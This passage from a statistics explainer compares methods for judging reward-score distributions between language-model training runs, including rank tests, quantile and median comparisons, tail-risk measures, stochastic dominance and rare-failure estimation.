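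The paired version corrects the standard error but doesn't change θ. In the earlier example with five prompts, θ was 0.42 even though B scored higher on four of them. Someone choosing a model usually wants to know which one would give the better response to the same prompt. To estimate that, an analyst can calculate B's share of wins on each prompt and average the shares, which gives 0.8 in the example. Each prompt's share is then one observation, and an ordinary confidence interval for a mean applies if there are enough prompts. The average also stays the same if the reward model adds a constant to all the rewards for one prompt.

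### What a better standard error can't fix

For Karch's pair with equal medians and θ = 0.5625, a corrected test still rejects, and it is right to because θ is not ½. With 1,000 responses per run, a typical 95% interval for θ runs from 0.54 to 0.59. The team would be wrong only if it reported that the median rose. In the variant of that pair where the medians differ but θ is exactly ½, the corrected test rejects 5% of the time. That is the right rate for a test of θ, but it means the test can't detect the difference in medians.

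Oku constructed a more extreme pair. Half of each run's scores lie between 0 and 1, and half between 1 and 2, so both medians are 1. Within each half, A's scores bunch towards the bottom and B's towards the top. θ is 0.73, close to the maximum of ¾ for continuous scores with equal medians. With only 30 responses per run, a corrected test would usually reject.

Fagerland and Sandvik used simulations to judge rank tests as comparisons of means or medians. By that standard, the corrected tests did little better than the original, because a more accurate standard error can't help much when skewness has moved θ away from ½.

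θ can also fail to rank three or more runs. In the following example, which Oku also uses, each run produces its three scores equally often.

| Run | Scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 6 | 5 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |

P's 2 and 4 each beat Q's 1, and P's 9 beats all three of Q's scores, so P wins 5 of the 9 pairs. Q also beats R in 5 of 9 pairs, and R beats P in 5 of 9, so no run is best, as in rock, paper, scissors. More data would not resolve this cycle, because with 1,000 responses from each run, a corrected test would find any one of these three differences significant about 98% of the time.

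Lumley (2015), in *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test*, points out that nearly all rank tests can produce such cycles. Comparing means or medians can't, because each run gets a single number, and numbers can always be put in order. Cycles are also impossible if, in every pair of runs, one is at least as likely as the other to exceed every threshold. In any cycle of three, at least one θ must be below about 0.62, so at least two of the runs must be fairly evenly matched. Recipes that a team is still choosing between may well be that close.

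Comparing every run with a shared baseline would give a ranking, but the ranking depends on the baseline. If R is the baseline, Q wins 5 of 9 pairs against it and P wins 4, so Q ranks above P even though P beats Q directly. Ranking all nine scores together produces a three-way tie, because each run's ranks add up to 15.

P and Q also show that θ and the medians can rank two runs differently. P wins more pairs, but its median is 4 and Q's is 6, so a team that read even a corrected test as a test of medians would wrongly conclude that P has the higher median.

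Finally, θ doesn't depend on how much a response wins or loses by. In another of Karch's examples, every control patient improves by 1 point, while 90% of therapy patients don't improve at all and 10% improve by 20 points. The therapy group's mean improvement is 2 points, twice the control group's, but a random therapy patient improves more than a random control patient only 10% of the time. Karch argues that comparing means and comparing individuals are different questions, and that researchers have to decide which one they are asking.

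Reversing the signs gives a case closer to safety training. Run A loses 1 point on every response, while run B loses nothing on 90% of its responses and 20 points on the other 10%. B wins 90% of pairs although its average loss is twice as large, so a team worried about rare, very bad responses can't rely on a high θ.

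## How can medians and other quantiles be compared directly?

A team that wants to report a higher median can estimate the two medians and calculate an interval for their difference. The same approach works for other quantiles, and comparing several of them shows which part of the distribution changed. The methods in this section treat responses as independent. If both models answer the same prompts, or each recipe has several runs, the team has to resample whole prompts or runs rather than individual responses.

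### Testing the difference in medians

The obvious test shuffles the scores between the runs several thousand times and checks how often the shuffled medians differ by as much as the real ones. Chung and Romano showed that this test generally fails unless the two distributions have the same density at the median. The density f is the share of scores per point of the scale. A sample median varies more where scores are sparse, and its variance is about 1/(4nf²) for n responses. If two runs have the same median and n responses each, the difference between their sample medians has variance

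(1/f_A² + 1/f_B²) / (4n).

After shuffling, both groups behave like samples from a mixture of the runs, whose density is the average of f_A and f_B. Suppose f_A is 1 and f_B is 0.2. The difference between the medians then has a true variance of 26/(4n), but a variance of only 5.6/(4n) under shuffling. The true standard deviation is more than twice the shuffled one, so a one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly rejects about 22% of the time. Equal sample sizes don't correct this, although they do correct the similar problem in a permutation test of means.

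Studentizing corrects this test in large samples, as it does the Mann–Whitney test. Chung and Romano divided the difference in medians by a bootstrap standard error, which can be calculated for a median without random resampling. With three scores, the resampled median is the middle score with probability 13/27, and the lowest or highest with probability 7/27 each. For scores of 1, 3 and 6, the variance around the observed median is therefore (4 + 9) × 7/27 = 3.4, and for 2, 5 and 8 it is 4.7. The medians, 3 and 5, differ by 2 with a standard error of √(3.4 + 4.7) = 2.8, so the studentized difference is 0.7.

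Chung and Romano simulated pairs of distributions with equal medians 10,000 times each. These are some of the false rejection rates for one-sided tests at the 5% level:

| Distributions | Ratio of densities at the median | Responses per run | Plain shuffling | Studentized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviations 1 and 5 | 5 | 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| Normal, standard deviations 1 and 5 | 5 | 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% |
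| Logistic and uniform | 5 | 101 | 22.6% | 6.9% |
| Logistic and uniform | 5 | 401 | 22.6% | 5.7% |
| Laplace and exponential | 1 | 101 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Laplace and exponential | 1 | 401 | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The Laplace distribution is symmetric and the exponential is strongly skewed, but plain shuffling works for this pair because the densities happen to match at the median. The repair does need a fair amount of data. With samples of 13 and 21, the studentized test still rejected 14.6% of the time for the normal pair. (For samples of 101 and 201, the published rates for plain shuffling in the first two pairs are identical to those for 201 and 201. The variance formula gives about 12% for the unequal samples, so this looks like a copying error.)

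The bootstrap gives both a test and a confidence interval for the difference in medians. The analyst repeatedly resamples each run's scores separately and computes the difference in medians each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. In *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions*, Wilcox and Rousselet (2023) compute the p-value by doubling the share of differences on the less common side of zero. They count each difference of exactly zero as half above and half below, which matters when many scores are tied.

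Quantile regression produces the same estimate and can include other variables. To fit a 90% quantile, it finds the value that minimizes the weighted sum of distances to the scores, with a weight of 0.9 for scores above the value and 0.1 for scores below it. Equal weights give the median. If the only explanatory variable is an indicator that equals 0 for run A and 1 for run B, its coefficient is the difference between the two sample quantiles. As Wilcox and Rousselet point out, such an estimate is based on only one or two scores from each run. With response length added to the regression, the coefficient compares responses of equal length. This could hide part of a recipe's effect if the recipe also makes responses longer.

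### Mood's median test

Mood's median test pools the scores, finds the pooled median and compares the share of each run's scores that lie above it. It sounds like exactly what the team needs, but its usual variance formula also assumes identical distributions. Bandyopadhyay, Biswas and Dutta (2010), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Tests for the Generalized Behrens-Fisher Problem*, give the correct large-sample variance when only the medians are equal. Let λ be the share of all scores that come from run A, and R the ratio f_A/f_B at the median. The true variance is then

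(1 − λ + λR²) / (1 − λ + λR)²

times the assumed one. This is an average of squares divided by the square of an average, so it can't be less than 1. In large samples, differences in density can therefore make Mood's test reject equal medians too often, but never too rarely.

For R = 5 and equal sample sizes, the ratio is 1.44 and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 10% of the time. The rejection rate rises to about 14% if only a sixth of the scores come from the run with the higher density, and falls to about 6% if five sixths do. For normal distributions, the narrower run has the higher density, so Mood's test does worst when that run has fewer responses, whereas the Mann–Whitney test does worst when the wider run has fewer.

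A correction by Fligner and Rust estimates R by counting how many of each run's scores fall in a narrow window around the pooled median. With 500 responses per run, the window in the version that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used would run from the 468th to the 532nd of the 1,000 pooled scores. They simulated ten kinds of distribution, with 20 scores per group and one group twice as spread out as the other. The corrected Mood test rejected equal medians between 4.8% and 5.3% of the time. A corrected rank test based on placements, which is older than the Brunner–Munzel test and related to it, rejected up to 10.5% of the time when the distributions were skewed.

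Mood's test does this by ignoring how far above or below the pooled median a score lies, which usually lowers its power. When normal-looking distributions differed only by one particular shift, the corrected Mood test detected the difference 38.5% of the time and the corrected rank test 46.7%. With flat distributions the gap was much larger, 37.7% against 64.7%. Mood's test did better only with very heavy tails, at 39.8% against 29.8%. It also gives no estimate of the difference, so an interval for the difference in medians is usually more useful.

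### Differences across the whole distribution

In the 1970s, Doksum and Lehmann suggested comparing two distributions, A and B, by subtracting each quantile of A from the same quantile of B. Wilcox and others developed this into a practical method, and the curve of differences is usually called the shift function. If B is just A shifted by a constant, the curve is a horizontal line. If B differs only in having a wider spread, the curve slopes upwards, from below zero at the low quantiles to above zero at the high ones.

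In Karch's pair, A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. B's scores have the same distribution below the median of 0.5 but extend twice as far above it. The quantile difference, B minus A, is zero up to the median, then rises to 0.25 at the 75th percentile and 0.40 at the 90th. A Mann–Whitney p-value can't show that B is better only in its upper half.

The standard error of a sample quantile at percentage p is approximately

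√(p(1 − p)/n) / f,

where f is now the density at that quantile. The square root is the uncertainty in the share of scores below a point, and dividing by f converts this into points on the score scale. At 90% with 500 responses, the square root is 0.0134. A's density there is 1, so its standard error is 0.013. B's density is 0.5, so its standard error is 0.027. The difference of 0.40 has a standard error of √(0.013² + 0.027²) = 0.030, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.46.

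The formula requires a continuous distribution with a well-defined, positive density at the quantile. B fails this condition at its median, where its density drops abruptly from 1 to 0.5. Using the density just below the median gives a standard error of 0.022, and using the density just above it gives 0.045. Neither describes the error on both sides, because an overestimate of the median is typically twice as large as an underestimate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the same lopsided distribution for a related kind of quantile in *Upper- and Lower-Quantile Functions with an Emphasis on Discrete Populations*. Their formula for the distribution's mean implies that B's sample median is about 0.009 too high on average with 500 responses.

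An interval based on order statistics (the sorted scores) does not require the density. The 228th of B's 500 sorted scores lies above the true median only if fewer than 228 scores fall below that median. Each score falls below it with probability ½, so the chance of this is the same as the chance of getting fewer than 228 heads in 500 fair coin tosses, which is 2.2%. The 273rd score has the same chance of lying below the median. The interval from the 228th score to the 273rd therefore contains the median about 95.6% of the time, whatever the distribution's shape. For B it typically runs from 0.46 to 0.59, reaching about twice as far above the true median as below it.

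Two such intervals give an interval for the difference, B minus A. Its lower limit is the bottom of B's interval minus the top of A's, and its upper limit is the top of B's minus the bottom of A's (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues, 2016, *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*). If each interval has 97.5% coverage, the interval for the difference has at least 95%. Here the intervals run from the 225th score to the 276th, typically 0.45 to 0.55 for A and 0.45 to 0.60 for B, so the interval for the difference is −0.10 to 0.15. This guarantee makes the interval wider than it needs to be, by about 60% when the two medians are estimated equally precisely.

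| Percentage | A's quantile | B's quantile | Difference | Typical 95% interval, 500 responses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.49 |

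The first three rows show that B did not improve the worst responses. Their intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small changes, which a nonsignificant p-value alone could not do.

Most analysts would use bootstrap intervals at all seven percentages. The Python statistics package Pingouin plots a shift function with such intervals. The jump in B's density is a problem for the bootstrap too. Knight (1998), in *Bootstrapping sample quantiles in non-regular cases*, proved that the bootstrap generally gives the wrong distribution for a sample quantile at such a jump. The problem is small for this pair. In a large-sample calculation, the bootstrap interval for the difference in medians still has close to 95% coverage, but it lies entirely above zero about 3.7% of the time and entirely below zero only 1.6% of the time, so the false findings mostly favour B. A peak of nearly identical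 refusals next to the median could have a similar effect on real rewards.

The difference between two distributions can also change sign from one quantile to another. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to imitate a teacher model of the same size, and measured the loss on each token, where lower is better. One student learned only from the teacher's five most likely tokens at each step. Its median loss was lower than the teacher's (0.525 against 0.609), but its 95% quantile was higher (7.82 against 5.57), and so was its mean. Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, a judge model's ratings of their stories correlated strongly with the median loss and hardly at all with the mean loss. Rare, very bad tokens may have little effect on ratings of short stories, so this doesn't show that the median is the better summary for safety.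 Guo and colleagues recommend reporting several percentiles alongside the mean.

### Are quantiles too noisy?

For normally distributed scores, quantile estimates are noisier than means. Matching the precision of a mean takes about 1.6 times as many responses for a median and 2.9 times as many for a 90% quantile. With automatic grading, the extra responses may be easy to obtain.

When a change affects only some responses, comparing a quantile in the affected range can detect it with fewer responses than comparing means, even though the quantile has a larger standard error. The difference in means is smaller because it also averages over the unaffected responses. In Karch's pair, with 500 responses per run, B's mean is higher by 0.125, which is about 5 standard errors, while the difference between the 90% quantiles is about 13 standard errors.

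The Harrell–Davis estimate can reduce the noise. It is a weighted average of all the sorted scores, with the largest weights near the desired quantile. For the median of three scores, the weights are 7/27, 13/27 and 7/27, the same as the bootstrap probabilities above. Scores of 1, 3 and 6 give 88/27, or about 3.26, instead of 3. Wilcox (2015) notes in *Global comparisons of medians and other quantiles in a one-way design* that this estimate of the median is more precise than the usual sample median when the scores are normal or have light tails, but less precise when the tails are heavy enough.

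### Testing several quantiles

Seven 95% intervals give a team seven chances of a false finding. If the intervals were independent and the runs identical, at least one interval would exclude zero 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30% of the time. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, also give 30% as an example of the false-positive rate when analysts test many quantiles at the 5% level. Neighbouring quantiles tend to rise and fall together, so the actual rate for a few of them is lower. Wilcox and Rousselet tested all nine deciles (10%, 20%, ..., 90%) in designs that would suit two recipes applied to two base models. Their overall false rejection rate was about half of the 37% expected if the tests were independent.

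The same problem arises if a team plots the whole curve and then tests only the quantile with the largest difference, because it has in effect tested every quantile it looked at. The team can avoid this by naming one quantile before seeing the scores, choosing a quantile on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half, or adjusting for all the quantiles it examined.

The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of quantiles. With seven quantiles, each interval needs 99.3% coverage and becomes about 37% wider. For Karch's pair, the adjusted interval for the difference is 0.32 to 0.48 at the 90% quantile and −0.04 to 0.04 at the 5% quantile. The adjusted intervals also test pure shift, because if it held, a single value should lie inside all of them. No value lies inside both of these, so the team can rule out pure shift, the assumption that would have allowed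 it to read the Mann–Whitney test as a test of medians.

Hochberg's method is a less strict way to correct p-values for multiple tests. The analyst compares the largest p-value with 5%, the next largest with 5%/2, the next with 5%/3 and so on. Once a p-value is at or below its threshold, the analyst rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Wilcox and Rousselet prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which rejects at least as often but kept the overall false rejection rate below 5% in their simulations.

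However, those error rates came from groups with no differences. In Karch's pair, three of the seven differences are real and easy to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method then compares the smallest of the other four p-values with 4/7 of 5%, or 2.9%. If those four tests were independent, it would falsely reject at least one of them about 11% of the time. The method allows this because it limits only the expected share of false findings among all findings. A team that wants to avoid even one false claim about a quantile should use Hochberg's method.

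Goldman and Kaplan instead adapt the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They prove that an analyst can report every score at which the gap exceeds the test's critical value and still keep the overall false rejection rate at 5%. With 500 responses from each run in Karch's pair, the analyst would typically report scores from about 0.67 to 1.33. The method is weak in the tails. In one of their examples, 20 observations should lie between 0 and 1 and five exceed a million, yet a one-sample version of the test fails to reject at the 10% level. Goldman and Kaplan also provide a version that is equally sensitive across the distribution.

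### Medians of scores with many ties

On a short judge scale, the median can jump by a whole point when the scores have hardly changed. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores, with these shares:

| Score | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 21% | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Run B | 19% | 30% | 30% | 21% |

The share of responses scoring 8 or less is 51% for A and 49% for B, so the medians are 8 and 9. With 501 responses per run, B's sample median is one point higher in about 45% of comparisons, the two are equal in 44%, and A's is higher in 11%. More responses would make the one-point difference appear more reliably, but it would still reflect a change in only 2% of the scores.

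Tied scores also invalidate the usual formulas, because a discrete distribution has no density. Wilcox drew 3,000 samples of 500 scores each from a distribution with 31 possible values and found only five different sample medians. A normal approximation makes little sense for an estimate that takes so few values. The Harrell–Davis estimates for the same samples were all different.

Another option is the mid-quantile, which Chen and colleagues review. It counts half of the responses at each score as lying below that score, then interpolates linearly between the possible scores. By this count, 36% of run A's responses lie below 8 and 66% lie below 9. The 50% point is 14/30 of the way from 8 to 9, at 8.47.

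| Summary | Run A | Run B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harrell–Davis median, 501 responses | 8.33 | 8.67 | 0.35 |
| Mid-quantile at 50% | 8.47 | 8.53 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 8.47 | 8.53 | 0.06 |

(The differences come from unrounded values.) The Harrell–Davis estimate softens the jump by an amount that depends on the sample size. With 5,000 responses per run, its difference would be 0.84, because the estimate approaches the ordinary median as the sample grows. The mid-quantile doesn't have this dependence on sample size, but it describes a smoothed version of the distribution. Chen and colleagues show that ranges calculated from mid-quantiles can contain fewer of the actual scores than intended.

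The Harrell–Davis estimate also performs badly when nearly half of the scores are at one end of the scale. Wilcox combined it with a bootstrap to compare the medians of four groups. With 21 possible scores, the false rejection rate was between 5.0% and 7.0%. With 11 possible scores and 47% of the observed scores at the lowest value, the rate was 8.8% with 20 scores per group and 15.4% with 50. Wilcox needed about 180 per group to control it. A judge that gives the top mark to 47% of responses would produce the same case with the scale reversed.

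Chernozhukov and colleagues' method is safer for tied scores. They first calculate a band around each run's cumulative distribution, then read off which scores could be the quantile. In the example, the share of A's responses scoring 8 or less is 51%, give or take about 4 percentage points, so A's median could be 8 or 9. The same is true of B's, so the difference could be −1, 0 or 1. This range is uninformative, but it correctly reflects the uncertainty. Reporting the share of responses at or above each score is more useful, because small changes in the data change those shares only slightly. The share of responses scoring 9 or 10 is 2 percentage points higher for B than for A, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

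Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, used median scores to look for censorship specific to one provider. A judge model scored answers for signs such as evasiveness, on scales of 2 to 10 points. For each question, they subtracted the median score of the other models from the audited model's score. They then took the median of these differences and bootstrapped it by resampling the questions 20,000 times. They avoided means because the steps between verbal categories may not be equal, but subtracting scores also assumes equal steps. The bootstrap is also doubtful when a small change in the scores could make the median jump. These problems might overturn a close result, but not a large and consistent deviation.

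### Quantile differences and individual prompts

A quantile difference compares two distributions, and it can differ from the change on a given prompt. Suppose run A scores 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on five prompts, and run B scores 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on the same prompts. Every quantile difference is zero because the sorted scores are identical, but B scores 8 points higher than A on the first prompt and 8 points lower on the last.

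For Karch's pair, the difference of 0.40 at the 90th percentile means B's high scores are higher than A's, but those scores may come from different prompts. The team could conclude that B had improved on the prompts A already handled well only if the prompts, ordered by score, came in the same order for both models.

Quantiles of the differences within prompts show how rewards changed on individual prompts. In the five-prompt example, the differences are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, so two of the five prompts lost reward. With a single response per prompt, chance differences between responses would produce gains and losses even if the two models were identical. Averaging several responses per prompt before subtracting reduces this noise, but it also hides a single terrible response among several good ones.

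## What if the concern is rare, very bad responses?

Comparing ranks or medians can miss a small share of terrible responses. Suppose run A's scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a new recipe produces run C. For 95% of C's responses, the scores follow A's distribution with 0.1 added. The other 5% score −10.

C still comes out ahead on θ. Its failures lose to every score from A. An ordinary response from C loses only if A's score is more than 0.1 above what C would have scored without the extra 0.1. For two independent draws from A's distribution, the probability of this is 0.9²/2 = 0.405. An ordinary response therefore wins 59.5% of the time, and

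θ = 0.95 × 0.595 = 0.565.

C also has the higher median, 0.574 against 0.5 for A. C's median m satisfies 0.05 + 0.95(m − 0.1) = 0.5, because 5% of the scores are −10 and the rest of the lower half lies between 0.1 and m. But C's mean is lower, at 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.07, against 0.5 for A.

With 300 responses per run, the Mann–Whitney test rejects its null hypothesis about 79% of the time, almost always in C's favour, and the Brunner–Munzel test gives similar results. C could fail on almost 16% of its responses before θ fell to ½, and on almost 17% before its median fell to A's. Both limits would be the same if each failure scored −1,000.

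### Measures that reflect the tail

A failure rate is the share of responses that score below a threshold t, or P(S < t) for a random score S. The team has to fix t before it sees the scores, just as it would name a quantile in advance. A low quantile Q(p) fixes the share p instead. Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst share p of responses:

ES(p) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ Q(u) du.

An analyst can estimate the mean score of the worst fraction p of responses by averaging the lowest np of n scores. Some papers call this quantity conditional value at risk or tail value at risk.

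| Measure | Run A | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring below 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1% quantile | 0.01 | −10 |
| 10% quantile | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 0.005 | −10 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 0.05 | −4.94 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The 10% quantile favours C because the failures make up only 5% of the responses. Expected shortfall at 10% includes them, along with some ordinary responses. Expected shortfall at 100% is the mean, which is lower for C only because the failures score −10, far below the other responses. If each failure scored above −1.4, C would have the higher mean.

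### How many responses the tail requires

If a model fails on a share p of responses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team that sees no failures in 500 responses can rule out failure rates above about 0.6%, but not a rate of 0.5%. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because it shrinks to a single point at zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice in emergency medicine to use exact binomial intervals or the rule of three instead.

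Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would get through a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 59% of the time. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. A clean result is also much weaker evidence for distinguishing between very low failure rates. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but raises the odds of a 0.005% rate over a 0.01% rate by less than 3%.

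Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 4,670 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If two runs supply equal numbers of responses, the comparison also needs at least six failures to reach the 5% level, however many responses the team collects. Even when all k failures come from one run, the exact two-sided p-value is about 2 × (½)ᵏ, which is 0.06 for five failures and 0.03 for six. C would easily reach this minimum, since 300 responses would contain about 15 failures, with a greater than 99% chance of at least six.

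Low quantiles are just as hard to estimate. A sample of 500 responses contains about five below the 1% quantile on average, but could easily contain anywhere from one to ten. With fewer than 368 responses, a 95% interval based on the sorted scores has no lower limit, because the chance that every score lies above the 1% quantile is more than 2.5%. Expected shortfall for the worst 1% of 500 responses is the average of the five lowest scores, so a single −10 among otherwise ordinary scores lowers it by about 2 points.

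The bootstrap can't produce failures that aren't in the original sample. If a model fails on 0.5% of responses, 22% of samples of 300 contain no failures. Resamples drawn from those samples contain none either, so the interval for expected shortfall will be narrow and badly wrong.

These calculations assume independent responses, so 20 responses to each of 25 prompts don't count as 500 independent ones. Reports also need to state whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The developers had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the responses was harmful.

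### Stochastic dominance

Tail measures require the team to choose t or p. Stochastic dominance removes that choice by requiring one run to be at least as good as the other at every value. Run B dominates run A in the first order if

F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) for every t,

where F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. Equivalently, every quantile of B is at least as high as the same quantile of A. This is Mann and Whitney's ordering, except that the two runs may be equal at some thresholds. Run B dominates run A in the second order if

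ES_B(p) ≥ ES_A(p) for every p.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, since raising quantiles also raises their average. If B dominates A in either sense, B's mean is at least as high as A's. Anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer a run that dominates in the first order. For anyone who is also risk-averse, second-order dominance is enough.

First-order dominance also implies that θ is at least ½. If two scores are drawn independently from A, the first is higher half the time, counting ties as half. Replacing the first score with the score at the same quantile of B gives a random score from B that is never lower than the original. The score from B is therefore higher than the second score from A at least half the time, again counting ties as half.

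The reverse is false, as run C shows. Its θ is 0.565, but its lowest quantiles are far below A's, so it doesn't dominate A. A doesn't dominate C in the first order either, because C's other quantiles are higher. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes first-order dominance as a partial order because two distributions are incomparable whenever their cumulative distributions cross. C has the higher median and wins more pairs, but A dominates C in the second order because A's expected shortfall is higher at every p.

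The result about θ applies to independent scores and can fail when both models answer the same prompts. Suppose A scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five prompts, and B scores 6, 1, 2, 3 and 4. B's sorted scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so B dominates A, and the pooled θ is 0.52. But B scores lower than A on four of the five prompts. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (Ghosh and Nanda, 2021) gives a continuous example in which the dominating variable is almost never the larger.

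### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used dominance to rank language models from 2023. Real score distributions often cross, so they measured how far each pair fell short of dominance. For second-order dominance, they integrated each model's quantiles from 0 to p and squared the difference between the two integrals at each p. The violation ratio is the share of the total squared difference that comes from values of p where the supposedly better model is worse. It is 0 if that model fully dominates and 1 if the other does. They averaged each model's ratios over all its rivals, tested the differences with a bootstrap, and corrected for the number of pairs.

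Nitsure and colleagues compared how well 12 models follow instructions, using 5,000 test items and eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 came close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate. Mean win rate measures how often a model beats its rivals, so it is close to an average θ. They attribute the difference in rank to a fat lower tail, which win rates don't reflect.

The toxicity comparison used about 200,000 text completions from each of five models. MPT-30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most toxic, and within the Llama 2 family, larger models were more toxic. Second-order dominance, which gives more weight to the tail, produced the same overall ranking as first-order dominance.

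To combine metrics with different units, Nitsure and colleagues replaced each score with its percentile among all the models' scores. This makes the method less sensitive to rare, very bad responses. If the reward were the only metric, each of run C's −10s would become 0.025, the same value as A's lowest scores, and the second-order comparison would then rank C above A. Applying the dominance tests to each metric separately avoids this conversion. Nitsure and colleagues also did this, and for toxicity it gave the same overall order.

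More recent work uses dominance during training. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a second reward model that scored harm, called a cost model. The established method, Safe RLHF, limits the average cost. Their version required the quantiles of cost to improve on those of a reference model, with adjustable weights on the worst quantiles. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe when only the worst quantiles counted, 92% when all quantiles had equal weight, and 93% for Safe RLHF. These are averages over three seeds, and the model that produced the 97% had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF.

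The constraint is weaker than dominance because it adds up the quantiles that improved and leaves out those that got worse. With equal weights, run C would satisfy a modest version of it relative to A. Putting more weight on the worst quantiles may not fix this. If only the worst 10% counted, the constraint would still credit C for its higher quantiles between 5% and 10% and leave out its failures. C would get some credit unless all the weight were on the worst 5%.

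### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Developers can now sample responses on a very large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response, and counted failures in 20 categories. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a category's rate changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, they predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% using a set of prompts chosen to be difficult. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Even a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs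 once in 10 million.

Failures can also be rare among the responses to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that some prompts produced a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples, and that sampling each prompt many times could change which of two models looked safer. They matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a related model that fails more often, then weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the related one.

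A third approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each query produces a given behaviour. Among the riskiest queries, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a problem but too coarse to compare two similar recipes.

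*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. The paper studies responses of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) and responses that degenerate into repetition. A fixed procedure turns random numbers into prompts, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts to find 900 more whose responses are at least as extreme as the least extreme of the 100. It repeats this until enough responses reach the target.

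For Qwen3-14B, 10% of the initial responses passed 330 tokens. In the next set, 10% passed 562 tokens, and in the set after that, 39.4% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.0039. This took 2,800 responses. Direct sampling of the same number would have found about 11 cases, so the advantage over direct sampling is modest at this rate, but it is larger for rarer behaviour. One of the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.023%, from 3,700 responses. Direct sampling of that many would have found about one case.

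Eshra and colleagues checked four combinations of model and behaviour against direct sampling, running their method five times for each. For each combination, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered. Across all models, the estimates ranged from 0.023% to 100%.

The estimates depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For one Nemotron model, switching surrogates changed the estimated probability of an overlong response from 54.5% to 0.93%. Comparisons between models can also change. Two recent models fell into repetition at similar rates with one surrogate (5.7% and 5.0%), but their rates differed sevenfold with another (0.61% and 0.088%). The prompts are mostly unreadable strings of characters, and Eshra and colleagues stress that the results don't estimate how often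 users would see these behaviours.

To apply the method to safety, a team would need a score that worsens gradually as responses get closer to failure, the way length and repetition do. If a judge gives full marks to everything except outright failures, there are no intermediate levels for the method to use.

### When a plain failure rate is better

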